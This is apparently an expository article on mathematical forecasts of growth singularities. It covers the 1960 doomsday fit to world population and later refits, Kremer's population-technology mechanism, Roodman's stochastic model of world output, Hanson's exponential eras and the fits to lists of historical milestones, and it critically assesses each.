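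Having a vertical asymptote is a separate matter from growing fast. If u is the time left before the asymptote, e^(1/u) eventually outgrows every hyperbola, but it spreads its growth over more of the available time. The curve −log u lags behind every hyperbola and still becomes infinite on the same date.

An asymptote is also less sensitive than exponential growth to the choice of measure. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, but that rating is a logarithm of the odds of winning, so the same improvement is exponential when measured in odds. Taking a logarithm doesn't remove an asymptote, because if a quantity goes to infinity by some date, its logarithm does too.

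### Rising growth rates without an asymptote

A rising growth rate does not by itself imply a vertical asymptote. Ord shows this with the example of a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after that. An asymptote would follow if the measure obeyed the power-law equation, where a growth rate that rises with size means that B is above 0, and B above 0 means an asymptote.

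If the pattern continues, the growth rate after t months is 0.1t. The natural logarithm of y is the running total of the growth rate, which is 0.05t², so

y = e^(0.05t²)

After a year the measure is about 1,300 times its starting size, and after ten years it has more than 300 digits. By then it is growing at 1,200% a month, and that rate keeps rising forever. But the curve is finite at every date. In terms of size, its growth law is dy/dt = y·√(0.2·log y), which rises more slowly than y·log y and so fails the integral test for a vertical asymptote.

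The reciprocal of the growth rate shows the difference. A hyperbolic curve fitted to the first two months would have reciprocals of 10 and 5, and a straight line through them reaches zero in the third month. The actual reciprocal in the third month is 3.3, followed by 2.5 and 2. It falls by less each month and never reaches zero.

Even exponential growth in the growth rate does not produce a vertical asymptote. A growth rate of 3% that doubled every twenty years would reach 96% after a century and about 3,000% after two, but the quantity would still be finite. For an asymptote, the growth rate has to become infinite at a finite date, and quickly enough that its running total also becomes infinite. This condition concerns sizes far beyond any observed, which limits what a finite record can prove.

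### Two types of growth explosion

Economists make the same distinction using different terms. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Aghion, Jones and Jones define two types of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, growth rates increase without bound but remain finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time. Trammell and Korinek adopt both terms in *Economic growth under transformative AI* and distinguish these explosions from a permanent rise to a higher but constant growth rate, like the one after the Industrial Revolution.

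Ordinary economic models can produce each type. Aghion and colleagues obtain Type I by assuming that machines perform every task in producing goods while technology improves at a constant percentage rate. Output is then technology multiplied by capital, and part of its growth rate is proportional to the level of technology. If technology improves by 2% a year, that part doubles every 35 years indefinitely.

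Type II appears when machines also take over every task in producing ideas. New ideas then raise output, output adds to the stock of machines, and the machines produce more ideas. In simplified form, the level of technology follows the power-law equation with s = 1, and the remaining-time formula gives the date that Aghion and colleagues derive. There is an asymptote if B is above 0, but not if new ideas become harder to find as technology advances, so that B is zero or negative.

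A Type II curve has a definite date, its asymptote, but any date attached to a Type I curve must mark either the crossing of a threshold or the start of the new kind of growth. Aghion and colleagues note that writers differ on whether their proposed dates mark the start of Type I growth or a Type II infinity. They place Kurzweil with Type I, which fits his rejection of infinite quantities, and Vinge with Type II. Vinge's placement is doubtful, because his 1993 paper based its window on hardware trends and contained no equation that goes to infinity.

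The growth economist Robert Solow found infinite output at a fixed date much harder to accept than unlimited growth. Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) quotes his remark that it is one thing for a quantity to pass any bound eventually, and quite another for it to "exceed any stated bound before Christmas".

### What such a model can say about the years before

The foundation Open Philanthropy lists the prediction of infinite output among the objections to models of explosive growth. If that prediction were reason enough to reject these models entirely, exponentials would have to be rejected too, since they also reach impossible quantities when extended far enough. Biologists still use exponentials for the early growth of a population, because crowding has almost no effect while the population is small. Ord makes the same case for hyperbolic curves, which can describe a process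 well over a large range of sizes and then fail near some limit. Because they rise so fast, they will probably fail earlier than an exponential would, though not necessarily at a smaller size.

Such a curve can be accurate almost until its asymptote, even when growth has a ceiling. Suppose that a quantity initially grows at 3% a year with B = 1, and that a ceiling at 1,000 times its present size slows its growth in proportion to how much of the ceiling it has reached. Without the ceiling, the quantity would be 100 times its present size after 33.0 years and infinite after 33.3. With the ceiling, it reaches 100 times its present size only two months later than it would otherwise, and it reaches half the ceiling about two months after the asymptote date. The quantity never becomes infinite, but the asymptote date is a good estimate of when it approaches its limit.

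A limit on the growth rate has a different effect. If growth in the same example cannot exceed 30% a year, the quantity follows the hyperbola for thirty years, until it is ten times its present size, then grows exponentially to 27 times its present size on the asymptote date. If growth cannot exceed 4%, the quantity leaves the hyperbola after eight years and is only 3.6 times its present size on the asymptote date. Nothing remarkable happens on that date, since steady 3% growth would have made the quantity 2.7 times its present size. The asymptote's usefulness as a forecast therefore depends on how far the feedback continues before something interrupts it.

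Several things could interrupt hyperbolic growth. Roodman observes that calculus represents innovation as endless, infinitely small steps that spread instantly, whereas real inventions take time to adopt, and a feedback loop with a minimum duration cannot produce an infinity. When he adds natural resources to a version of his model, the explosive growth uses them up and turns into a collapse. He reads the infinity as a sign that the system is unstable, and thinks output could become enormous or fall sharply.

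Johansen and Sornette likewise treat an asymptote as an idealisation that foreshadows "an important transition or change of regime". Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, adds a practical reason for using one. Researchers disagree about how to measure intelligence and which level would count as a singularity, but a curve that goes to infinity passes every level on every such scale, so the date does not depend on which measure or level they choose. This works only if growth follows the curve until it has passed the levels people care about.

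World population left its hyperbolic curve before the asymptote. Yakovenko finds that the reciprocal of population fell from about 1800 to 2000 along a nearly straight line that would reach zero in 2030. After 2000 the data rise above the line because population growth slowed, and he estimates that the hyperbola stops being a good description within about 32 years of the asymptote.

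## The asymptote fitted to world population

In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a hyperbolic curve to two thousand years of world population and obtained the most famous asymptote date, Friday 13 November 2026. They were studying people, not machines, but Johansen and Sornette later applied the same kind of curve to share prices and economic output.

### People as a coalition against nature

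Von Foerster and colleagues started from an imaginary paradise with unlimited food and no dangers, where birth and death rates stay constant and the population grows exponentially. Biologists usually adjust this model so that growth slows as crowding increases, and the population follows an S-curve and levels off. The adjustment works for fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes, which compete for a limited supply and cannot coordinate.

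People can communicate, and the group argued that this reverses the effect of numbers. Individuals who communicate can form coalitions. If the coalitions grow until they include everyone, humanity becomes a single player in a two-player game against nature. A larger coalition might protect its members better and improve their living conditions, so the growth rate would rise with the size of the population, N. They made it proportional to N^(1/k), which is the power-law equation with B = 1/k. The solution is

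N = K/(t* − t)^k

where K is a constant and t* is the asymptote date, which they called "doomsday". In support they mentioned the growth of cities and of mass communication, which hardly tests an assumption about growth rates. The test was whether the curve fitted the historical record.

### The fit of 1960

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, after discarding those that seemed merely to repeat one another. A least-squares fit, which minimizes the sum of the squared errors, gave t* = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years, k = 0.990 ± 0.009 and K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10^11. The estimates typically lay about 7% from the curve. The feedback exponent B is 1/0.990, or 1.01. The population in any year is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until t*.

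The growth rate on this curve is 0.99 divided by the number of years left before the asymptote, or 1.5% a year in 1960, 5% in 2007 and 10% in 2017. Each doubling takes 50.3% of the remaining time, so the first three doublings after 1960 would have taken about 34, 17 and 8 years. The population on the day before the asymptote would have been 62 trillion, with about two square metres of land per person. The group wrote that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would "be squeezed to death".

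The decimal .87 falls in the middle of November, but the error of five and a half years is too large to identify a day. According to Kosmo's *Freitag, der 13* (2026), von Foerster chose a date within that range that was both a Friday the 13th and his birthday. Time (1960) reported that he did not really believe humanity would multiply to infinity in 66 years, and that he used the equation to show where accelerating growth leads. He wanted a "peoplo-stat", a kind of thermostat to hold the population at a fixed level. In 1960 this meant roughly halving the birth rate, to a little over two children per family. One suggestion was a heavy tax on larger families.

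The group also claimed that the date was stable. They said that Charlemagne, Elizabeth I and Napoleon could have used the formula with evidence from their own times to find the date to within 300, 110 and 30 years respectively. They put their own error at about ten years. They admitted that the formula worked less well for the distant past. It puts a lone "Adam" about 200 billion years ago, but astronomers then thought the universe was 24 billion years old.

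### Reading the date off a chart

A simple chart is enough to check the claim about Elizabeth and Napoleon. With k this close to 1, the reciprocal 1/N should fall to zero at t* along a nearly straight line, which can be drawn from two dated population figures. World population passed 2 billion in 1927 and 3 billion in 1960, so with N in billions, 1/N fell from 0.5 to 0.333 in 33 years. At the same pace, it would reach zero 66 years later, in 2026.

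The table repeats this calculation for each pair of neighbouring rows. The dates up to 1999 come from Johansen and Sornette, and the date for 8 billion comes from Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026).

| World population | Reached in | Reached on the 1960 formula in | Line from the previous row meets zero in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | about 1 | 1390 | |
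| 600 million | about 1600 | 1711 | 3200 |
| 1 billion | 1804 | 1838 | 2110 |
| 2 billion | 1927 | 1933 | 2050 |
| 3 billion | 1960 | 1965 | 2026 |
| 4 billion | 1974 | 1980 | 2016 |
| 5 billion | 1987 | 1990 | 2039 |
| 6 billion | 1999 | 1996 | 2059 |
| 8 billion | 2022 | 2004 | 2091 |

On these figures, a calculation made in Elizabeth I's reign would have put the date more than a thousand years too late, and one made in Napoleon's would have been off by about 80 years. The formula underestimates the population in the early centuries, giving about 95 million for the year 1 where the table has 300 million. The estimates available in 1960 were evidently closer to the curve than later ones are.

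Yakovenko reached a similar conclusion from a record going back to 10,000 BCE. He finds that the population grew exponentially until about 3000 BCE, roughly tripling every three thousand years. Growth then sped up gradually along a curve with an asymptote in 3130, close to the 3200 in the table for Elizabeth's time. Around 1700 the yearly increase quadrupled, and the population moved onto the steeper hyperbola with an asymptote in 2030. The hyperbola of 1960 therefore describes about three centuries of growth rather than twenty.

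He attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and the use of fossil fuels, and shows that atmospheric carbon dioxide rose linearly with population from 1700 to 2000. This fits his explanation, but the correlation does not establish which caused the other.

### A later date with a larger exponent

The straight-line method assumes that k = 1. If k can vary, a later date may fit about as well. The growth rate on the curve is k/(t* − t), so an observed growth rate determines only the ratio between k and the time left before the asymptote. Growth of 2% a year in 1970 fits an asymptote in 2030 with k = 1.2, in 2040 with k = 1.4, or in 2050 with k = 1.6. Population figures from other centuries narrow the choice, but the oldest are the least reliable.

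When Johansen and Sornette tried to fit the date and the exponent together, many combinations gave almost the same error. They therefore fixed the date in advance, plotted the logarithm of each quantity against the logarithm of the time left until that date, and took the exponent from the slope. Yakovenko reports their population exponents as 0.88 for 2030, 1.01 for 2040 and 1.14 for 2050, but this seems to be a misreading. In Johansen and Sornette's table, those exponents belong to a world share-price index and go with 2040, 2050 and a third date that is printed as 2050 but must be 2060. The trade-off between date and exponent still holds, since making the date a decade later raised the exponent by between 0.09 and 0.16 for each of the six share indices they tested.

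Fits to population itself show the same trade-off:

| Fit to world population | Asymptote date | k | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues, data to 1958 | 2027 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| Yakovenko, data to 2023 | 2030 | 1 | 1 |
| Johansen and Sornette, with oscillations, data to 1970 | 2034 | 1.20 | 0.83 |
| The same, data to 1980 | 2043 | 1.25 | 0.80 |
| The same, data to 1990 | 2043 | 1.24 | 0.81 |
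| The same, data to 1998 | 2056 | 1.39 | 0.72 |
| The same, data to October 1999 | 2062 | 1.46 | 0.68 |
| Johansen and Sornette, without oscillations, data to 1999 | 2078 | 1.9 | 0.53 |

The oscillations are waves around the main curve that get shorter toward the asymptote, each lasting a little over a third as long as the one before. Johansen and Sornette had found similar waves in materials about to break and in share prices before a crash. Adding them cut the typical error to about a quarter of its previous size. But the enlarged formula has seven adjustable numbers, and the population series had only 18 or 19 points, so the much closer fit is unsurprising.

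Their published date, 2052 ± 10, comes from refitting this formula after removing points from either end of the series or adding one. Seven of the eight versions gave dates between 2043 and 2062. The published date excludes the eighth, which stopped in 1970 and gave 2034, because it disagreed with the others. The ± 10 therefore measures how much the date varied between overlapping sets of data, and the true uncertainty is wider.

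The dates also moved later as newer data came in. The asymptote was 64 years away when fitted to data up to 1970, and still 62 years away when fitted to data up to October 1999.

Johansen and Sornette gained confidence in their population result because a similar formula, fitted to two centuries of the Dow Jones share index, gave a date of 2053. However, fits with dates of 2046 and 2067 had practically the same error, so the agreement with the population date is weak evidence.

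They knew that population growth had been slowing since 1970, and regarded this as the way growth in a real system levels off near an asymptote. The eighty years between 1970 and their date are only 4% of the two thousand years they studied, so on that scale the slowdown looks like part of one transition. But a forecast that allows the change to begin eighty years early gives little information about the 2050s.

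### Yakovenko's peak in 2030

Yakovenko keeps k = 1 but replaces the time left in the formula N = K/(t* − t) with √((t* − t)² + τ²), where τ is 32 years. The extra term makes almost no difference long before 2030, but close to 2030 it keeps the denominator from reaching zero. The population peaks at 8.23 billion in that year, then falls as fast as it rose, to 5.8 billion in 2062. He prefers 2030 to a later date because curves rounded off this way around 2040 or 2050 cannot fit the data since 2000, so his date depends on this particular rounding as well as on the hyperbola.

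He also offers a reason for the rounding. The growth time, which is the reciprocal of the growth rate, cannot keep shrinking once it is about as long as a human life. On his curve it never falls below 64 years, but the real growth time has been shorter. According to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*, growth peaked at about 2.3% a year in 1963, which is a growth time of 43 years. His curve follows the number of people well, but its growth rate peaks at 1.6% in 1998, 35 years too late.

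The United Nations expects a much later peak. Its 2024 projections, as IBTimes UK reports them, have the population growing from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then declining slightly. Yakovenko replies that his date roughly agrees with the UN's low scenarios, and that the UN has been moving its expected peak earlier. He thinks his main findings would hold even if the peak came a decade or two later than he predicts.

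Estimates of world population for late 2026 are around 8.3 billion, already above his maximum. He fitted World Bank figures, which run slightly lower than the UN's, so an excess this small does not refute him, but several more years of growth near the recent pace would.

### Kremer's mechanism and why it stopped working

A good fit does not explain why growth should speed up. The economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism in 1993, which Johansen and Sornette set out in three steps, using N for population and A for the level of technology.

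1. Output is proportional to (A·N)^(1−α), where α is between 0 and 1. Doubling the number of workers therefore less than doubles output.
2. Output per person stays at subsistence level, because people turn any surplus into more children. Population is then as large as technology allows, and is proportional to A^((1−α)/α). With α = 1/3, for example, doubling A makes room for four times as many people.
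3. A larger population includes more people who have exceptional ideas, and everyone can use an idea once it exists. The growth rate of A is therefore proportional to N.

The second step makes the growth rate of N a fixed multiple of the growth rate of A, and the third makes the growth rate of A proportional to N. The growth rate of N is therefore proportional to N, which gives the hyperbolic equation with B = 1. Kremer thus derived the exponent that von Foerster's group had found by fitting.

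Kremer tested the result on population estimates going back to 1 million BCE and found that the growth rate rose roughly in proportion to population. The estimates are a weak point because, as Johansen and Sornette mention, statistics for past centuries all come from some kind of statistical model, so some of the smoothness may come from the models.

Kremer's model can also be tested without a long series of population estimates. Four regions were cut off from one another for a long time: Eurasia with Africa, the Americas, Australia, and Tasmania. The model implies that technology advanced faster in the regions with more people, and it did. But four regions make a small sample, and they differed in many ways besides population, including their native crops and animals.

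The curve failed because the second step stopped holding. In the twentieth century, people who could afford more children began to have fewer. Between 1960 and 1974 world population grew by about 2.1% a year, then by 1.7% until 1987, 1.5% until 1999 and 1.25% until 2022. The 1960 formula gives 2.9% for 1993.

The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". Dalkhat Ediev, a demographer quoted in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, attributes the acceleration to falling mortality, above all among children. Once most children survive, further declines in child mortality can add little to growth. He still thinks the feedback between population and ideas may have been real, though it could not last.

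The historian Alan MacEachern, quoted in Tribune Online's *Scientist reacts to 1960 article predicting world will end on November 13* (2026), says the birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. This is close to the cut that von Foerster's group wanted. Ediev thinks people already had their own "peoplo-stat", since surveys almost everywhere find that they want about two children. Some governments did use force, as in China's one-child policy and India's sterilisation campaigns, but the economic demographer Dean Spears told Popular Science that birth rates would probably have fallen without these policies.

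According to Tiroler Tageszeitung's summary of his recent article in Science, the economist Javier Birchenall attributes the error to treating a temporary demographic change as a universal law. He sees the same error in forecasts that extend today's falling birth rates unchanged and in those that predict endlessly accelerating progress in AI.

### The replies in Science, and the day itself

The paper drew so many letters that Science printed two batches in 1961. Some writers called the prediction "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd". One objection, which The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) repeats, was that a population cannot double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. This is true, but on the 1960 formula the doubling time does not fall below nine months until the spring of 2025, when there would already be 120 billion people. Limits on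 fertility would have stopped the curve well before then, because the 10% annual growth on the curve in 2017 requires at least one birth a year for every ten people.

Harold Dorn wrote in Science in 1962 that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". The three authors replied that year with *'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies*. Titles from later issues, listed in Umpleby's *Papers on World Population*, show that the forecast held up longer than Dorn expected. James Serrin asked in 1975 whether doomsday was on target, and Umpleby reported in 1987 that world population was "still ahead of schedule".

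In the 1970s and 1980s, the curve was more accurate than many forecasts by professional demographers, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Forscher berechneten 1960 den Weltuntergang* (2026). The population reached 5 billion three years earlier than the formula predicted, but according to MacEachern, it began to fall behind the formula around 1993.

Much of this success was due to the 1960s, when the population grew faster than the formula required and moved ahead of the curve. From the mid-1970s it grew more slowly than the formula required, but the lead took almost two decades to disappear. During that time the population still seemed to fit the formula, and only the growth rate showed that the acceleration had ended.

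On 13 November 2026 about 8.3 billion people were alive. Yakovenko organised the Complexity Science Hub's *13 November 2026 Doomsday Conference*, an event in Vienna on the "sense and nonsense" of end-of-the-world predictions. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026) describes researchers meeting to discuss superintelligent computers, killer robots and antibiotic resistance, and to debate whether warnings of catastrophe help to prevent it. Some pointed to the ozone layer, where dire predictions and mounting evidence led governments to act. A population forecast that proved wrong because people heeded it would be a similar success, but schooling, contraception and city life did more to lower birth rates than the article in Science.

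### 1960 as the year the singularity was cancelled

In the Slate Star Codex essay *1960*, Scott Alexander connected the end of hyperbolic population growth with the technological singularity. He charted the world economy's doubling time through history. For thousands of years it shrank along a nearly straight line that would have reached zero in the early twenty-first century. Around 1960 it stopped shrinking, which he described as the singularity being cancelled. He explained this as Kremer's mechanism in reverse. New technology depends on the number of people who can invent it, so when population growth stopped being hyperbolic, output growth had to as well.

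The break looks sharper on his chart than it might on another because he plotted time as years before 2020 on a logarithmic scale, which spreads out the last few decades. If the scale counts back from 2050 or 2100 instead, the latest points bunch together and a straight line passes close to them. The AI researcher Paul Christiano avoided this problem by plotting doubling times against the size of the economy, which needs no reference year, and found the same pattern.

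The year 1960 is also slightly early for population. The reciprocal 1/N fell faster between 1960 and 1974 than in any other interval in the table of population dates, and the lines drawn from it begin to reach zero at later dates only after 1974.

Alexander left open the possibility of a singularity. The old loop needed births to produce more inventors, and births had stopped keeping pace. If an economy could spend its growing income on AI systems that do research, it could add inventors without more births, and growth rates might start to rise again.

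## The asymptotes fitted to world output and to lists of milestones

World output stayed near its accelerating path longer than world population did. From the 1960s people had fewer children but produced more each, and poorer countries such as China began to catch up with richer ones. Roodman chose to model output partly because he considers it a better measure than population of a society's capacity to innovate. His fit gives 2047, the best-known asymptote date for the world economy.

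### Roodman's random path

The series begins in 10,000 BCE, when about 4 million people lived on roughly $400 a year each in 1990 dollars, a total of $1.6 billion. It ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion. Output doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas the earliest doublings probably took millennia.

Earlier researchers mostly drew a smooth curve through such figures and treated each estimate's distance from it as a separate error. Roodman objected that a shock does not stay in its own century. An early invention or a plague changes everything that follows, so he modelled history as a random path:

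dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW

Y is gross world product. The term s·Y^(1+B) is the feedback of the ordinary hyperbolic equation, and δ·Y adds a constant rate of decay or growth. The last term adds a random shock, dW, at every instant, and σ sets the size of the shocks, so every run of the equation produces a different history. The approach comes from the mathematics used to price options. Roodman chose this form for the shocks because it makes the equation solvable. In the ordinary hyperbolic equation, the quantity Y^(−B) falls to zero in a straight line. With the shocks added, it fluctuates randomly, and output becomes infinite if it reaches zero.

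The estimate that B is 0.55 for world output comes from Roodman's fit. In the fitted model, half of all paths that start from the output of 2019 reach infinity by 2047, and the 95% range for that median year is 16 years either way. The model gives a probability of about 10^−69 that output never explodes, although Roodman had hoped that randomness would make the explosion merely possible.

That probability depends on the equation being right. At the size the economy had reached by 2019, the feedback is far stronger than decay or any likely run of bad luck, and the equation has no term that could stop it. The odds also depend heavily on the data. When Roodman extended the series back to 1 million BCE, the fitted model gave our ancestors a 98% chance of never taking off.

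| Data that Roodman used | B | Median explosion year |
|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BCE, with one figure per decade after 1950 (his preferred fit) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| From 1 million BCE, with one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 1 million BCE, with yearly figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| Preferred fit, with the oldest figures cut to 37% and later ones by less | 0.49 | 2050 |
| Preferred fit, with the oldest figures multiplied by 2.7 and later ones by less | 0.62 | 2043 |
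| Preferred fit, with data ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| Brad De Long's output estimates, with data ending in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |

The same method applied to world population gives 2175, with a standard error of 48 years, because it accounts for the slowdown in births.

### Why the fit gives 2047

A rough calculation that ignores the random shocks gives a later date. Doubling in the 19 years to 2019 means continuous growth of about 3.65% a year. With B = 0.55, the remaining-time formula gives 1/(0.55 × 0.0365), or about 50 years from 2019, which puts the asymptote near 2069.

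This uses the average rate over those years as the rate in 2019. A hyperbola through both levels would have been growing faster than that by 2019. At B = 0.55, each doubling takes 32% of the time left before the asymptote, so a 19-year doubling that began in 2000 puts the asymptote at about 2060. Both dates are well after 2047.

The difference arises because Roodman's model derives the expected growth rate from the size of the economy, not from recent growth. It uses values of s and B estimated from twelve thousand years of data. With B = 0.55, an asymptote 28 years away implies growth of about 6.5% in 2019, far above the actual rate. Roodman found that output had fallen increasingly far below the model's predictions since 1960. The projection assumes that this shortfall was due to chance and that the feedback returns to full strength at once. On the smooth curve, output in 2026 would be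 about two thirds higher than in 2019 and growing at more than 8% a year, far more than the world economy has achieved.

The date has also moved later. Fitted to data up to 2000, the asymptote was 31 years away, and fitted to data up to 2019, it was still 28 years away.

Roodman offers the model as an "outside view", a forecast based on how often such changes have happened before, to contrast with the usual forecast, which is based on present circumstances. Population growth is slowing, and output per person in the United States has grown by a steady 1.7% a year since 1820, so the usual forecast is that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less. Roodman argues that economists understand this steady growth less well than they think. Their standard models produce constant growth because they assume that technology improves at a constant rate. If output also pays for better technology,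 growth speeds up.

Roodman illustrates this with an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. In the first generation it adds one unit to each input. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation can invest four times as much, so each input rises from 2 to 6, and output rises to 6 × 6 = 36. Output grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second.

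He concludes that if the long pattern continues, another economic explosion will come, most plausibly through AI. He allows that the steady growth of the past two centuries may instead be a pause in the acceleration or a transition to slower growth. He cannot use his model to tell which, because it contains only one pattern for all of history.

### Hanson's sequence of exponential eras

The same record can be read as a few long periods of steady growth. The economist Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, modelled two million years of world output as a combination of exponentials. In the simplest version he adds them up:

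output = a₁·2^(t/T₁) + a₂·2^(t/T₂) + a₃·2^(t/T₃) + …

Each term has its own starting size a and its own constant doubling time T. The largest term sets the growth rate of the whole economy. A faster-growing term can be too small to notice for thousands of years and then overtake the rest. The growth rate rises during each transition, but between transitions it does not depend on the size of the economy, and a sum of a fixed number of exponentials has no vertical asymptote.

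In the version that Hanson prefers, a further number for each transition makes it sharp or gradual:

| Era | Doubling time | Became the largest part of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Farming replaced hunting sharply, probably because the two competed for the same land and labour. The transition from farming to industry was slow because they helped each other. When Hanson wrote, the world economy was doubling about every 15 years rather than every 6.3, which he explained by saying the world was still in the middle of the transition to industry. Growth has since slowed instead, and the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years.

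Hanson assumed that the next era would differ from industry by about as much as earlier eras had differed from their predecessors. Each era had doubled 150 to 240 times as fast as the one before it, counting the growth of animal brains as the era before hunting. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by those factors gives 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In the final version of the paper, Hanson puts the new doubling time in days and writes that the pattern "weakly suggests" such an era within a century.

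The timing is much less certain. If industry multiplied output by as much as hunting or farming had, the next era should have begun in 1976 or 1996. When Hanson counted only the doublings of the leading term, he got 2067 or 2075. The simple sum of four exponentials gave 1963, 2032 or 2066. He also tested what the models would have predicted in 1900. The simple sum would have predicted 35-fold growth in output by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred version would have predicted 22-fold growth and placed the industrial takeover in 2060 instead of 2020. Since the method can misdate a transition already under way by forty years, it gives little guidance on when the next one will begin.

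Hanson also fitted a hyperbola to his data. It went to infinity in 2004 and missed the estimates by 10% on average, compared with less than 2% for the exponentials. This comparison overstates the exponentials' advantage, because they have about eight adjustable parameters and a simple hyperbola has at most three.

Roodman points out that the two readings can lead to the same outcome, because such revolutions would also end in a singularity if they kept coming. If output doubled every two weeks in the next era and the era lasted nine doublings, it would be over in about four months. The era after it would last less than a day, and all the later ones together would take minutes. Hanson thinks an endless series is unreasonable and expects growth to reach physical limits at most a few decades after the next transition.

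### Whether the ancient data can decide

Ben Garfinkel, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, argues that the ancient figures are too unreliable to support a long hyperbolic trend. As far as he could tell, Michael Kremer's population estimates from 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE all come from "a single speculative paragraph" in a book published decades earlier. Growth clearly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he thinks a single transition explains that at least as well as a hyperbolic trend does.

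Whether population growth appears to have accelerated before industry can depend on the estimate for the year 1. Suppose that 4 million people lived in 10,000 BCE and 600 million in 1600. If 300 million lived in the year 1, the population doubled about every 1,600 years both before and after that date, which is exponential growth. If only 150 million did, the doubling time fell from about 1,900 years before the year 1 to about 800 years after it, and growth was accelerating long before industry. Historians cannot measure ancient populations well enough to choose between these cases.

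When Garfinkel fitted the power-law equation to population estimates up to 1700, he got a range for B of about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes both exponential growth and values that would give an asymptote. He gives the result little weight because the data are so unreliable. He also examined estimates based on radiocarbon dates from archaeological sites, which show isolated bursts of fast growth in different regions, often around the spread of intensive farming.

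Paul Christiano, who had found the accelerating pattern in his own charts, replied in the comments. He accepted that the figures between the years 1 and 1500 are too noisy to use, but thought that this removed only one of several pieces of evidence. He argued that growth has plainly accelerated since 1500, where the data are better, and that three exponentials have more adjustable numbers than a single accelerating curve. He added that the belief in a few distinct revolutions comes from the same kind of guesswork as the ancient figures. Garfinkel answered that the years after 1500 cannot settle the matter, because a transition lasting a few centuries would also look like acceleration. He also attributed part of the growth in that period to the one-off arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas. He concluded that the two readings are at least comparably plausible.

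When Roodman raised or lowered all the ancient figures together, his date moved only between 2043 and 2050. But this test shifts the whole ancient record in one direction, so it doesn't rule out that the record looks smooth because historians filled its gaps with smooth assumptions. Another of his tests favours Garfinkel. When Roodman fitted the model only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was larger than in about 95% of the simulated paths. Output was also unexpectedly high in 1870 and 1913, even when the fit included the earlier years of fast growth. Random shocks would rarely produce such a run of high values, so the nineteenth century looks like a break with the past.

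If growth stepped up only once, around the Industrial Revolution, the record contains no feedback exponent from which to calculate the date of an asymptote. There are still arguments that growth could speed up again, though the two below don't give a year. Holden Karnofsky, a colleague of Roodman's at Open Philanthropy, notes in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* that if industry was a new mode of growth, a still faster one might follow. Another colleague, Tom Davidson, describes an "ignorance perspective" in Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*. On this view, even someone who trusts no theory of why growth rose, or why it has been steady since 1900, should give some probability to another rise because growth has already risen enormously.

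### Milestones at ever shorter intervals

Other writers have looked for acceleration in lists of milestones, which doesn't require estimates of ancient output. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil charted the time between successive milestones, from the formation of the galaxy to the sequencing of the human genome. The intervals shrink from billions of years to decades. One of his charts used a list of 27 milestones by Theodore Modis, a forecaster in Geneva. Alexander Panov, a physicist in Moscow, independently compiled a list of 20.

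Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, turned each interval into a rate, as Panov had done, by dividing one by the number of years to the next event. An interval of 100 years becomes 0.01 milestones a year. He then looked for the curve that best fitted the rates:

- Modis's list: rate = 2.054/(2029 − year)
- Panov's list: rate = 1.886/(2027 − year)

Kurzweil had called this acceleration exponential, but an exponential curve fits far worse. Korotayev was surprised that Kurzweil had missed the asymptote in his own chart. The 2029 asymptote is unrelated to Kurzweil's 2029 date for human-level AI, which is based on the cost of computing.

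With a constant near 2, the next milestone comes after about half the time remaining before the asymptote. The typical interval is a thousand years when two thousand years remain, and a century when two hundred remain. The milestone rate r follows dr/dt = r²/2, which is hyperbolic growth with B = 1. The number of milestones also becomes infinite by the asymptote date, but very slowly, since the remaining time shrinks by about half with each one.

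Each curve accounts for 99.9% of the variation in the rates, and the asymptote dates nearly match the one von Foerster's group found for population. Korotayev's *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, a later version of the article, explains why he came to trust the fits. He had doubted the choice and dating of the milestones, but Modis and Panov had no source in common. Modis relied on English-language works, an encyclopedia and a museum's timeline, while Panov relied mostly on Russian scientists. Only the origin of life has practically the same name and date on both lists.

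### Who chooses the milestones

Lists of milestones drawn from different sources can still share a habit of giving more detail to recent times. If someone compiles a list in which each event is half as long ago as the one before, at 8,000 years, 4,000, 2,000, 1,000 and so on, the interval after each event is half its age, and the rate of events is exactly 2 divided by that age. This is Korotayev's equation, with the asymptote at the date the list was made. Anyone who covers the whole past with more detail for recent times will produce something similar, whatever the true pace of change.

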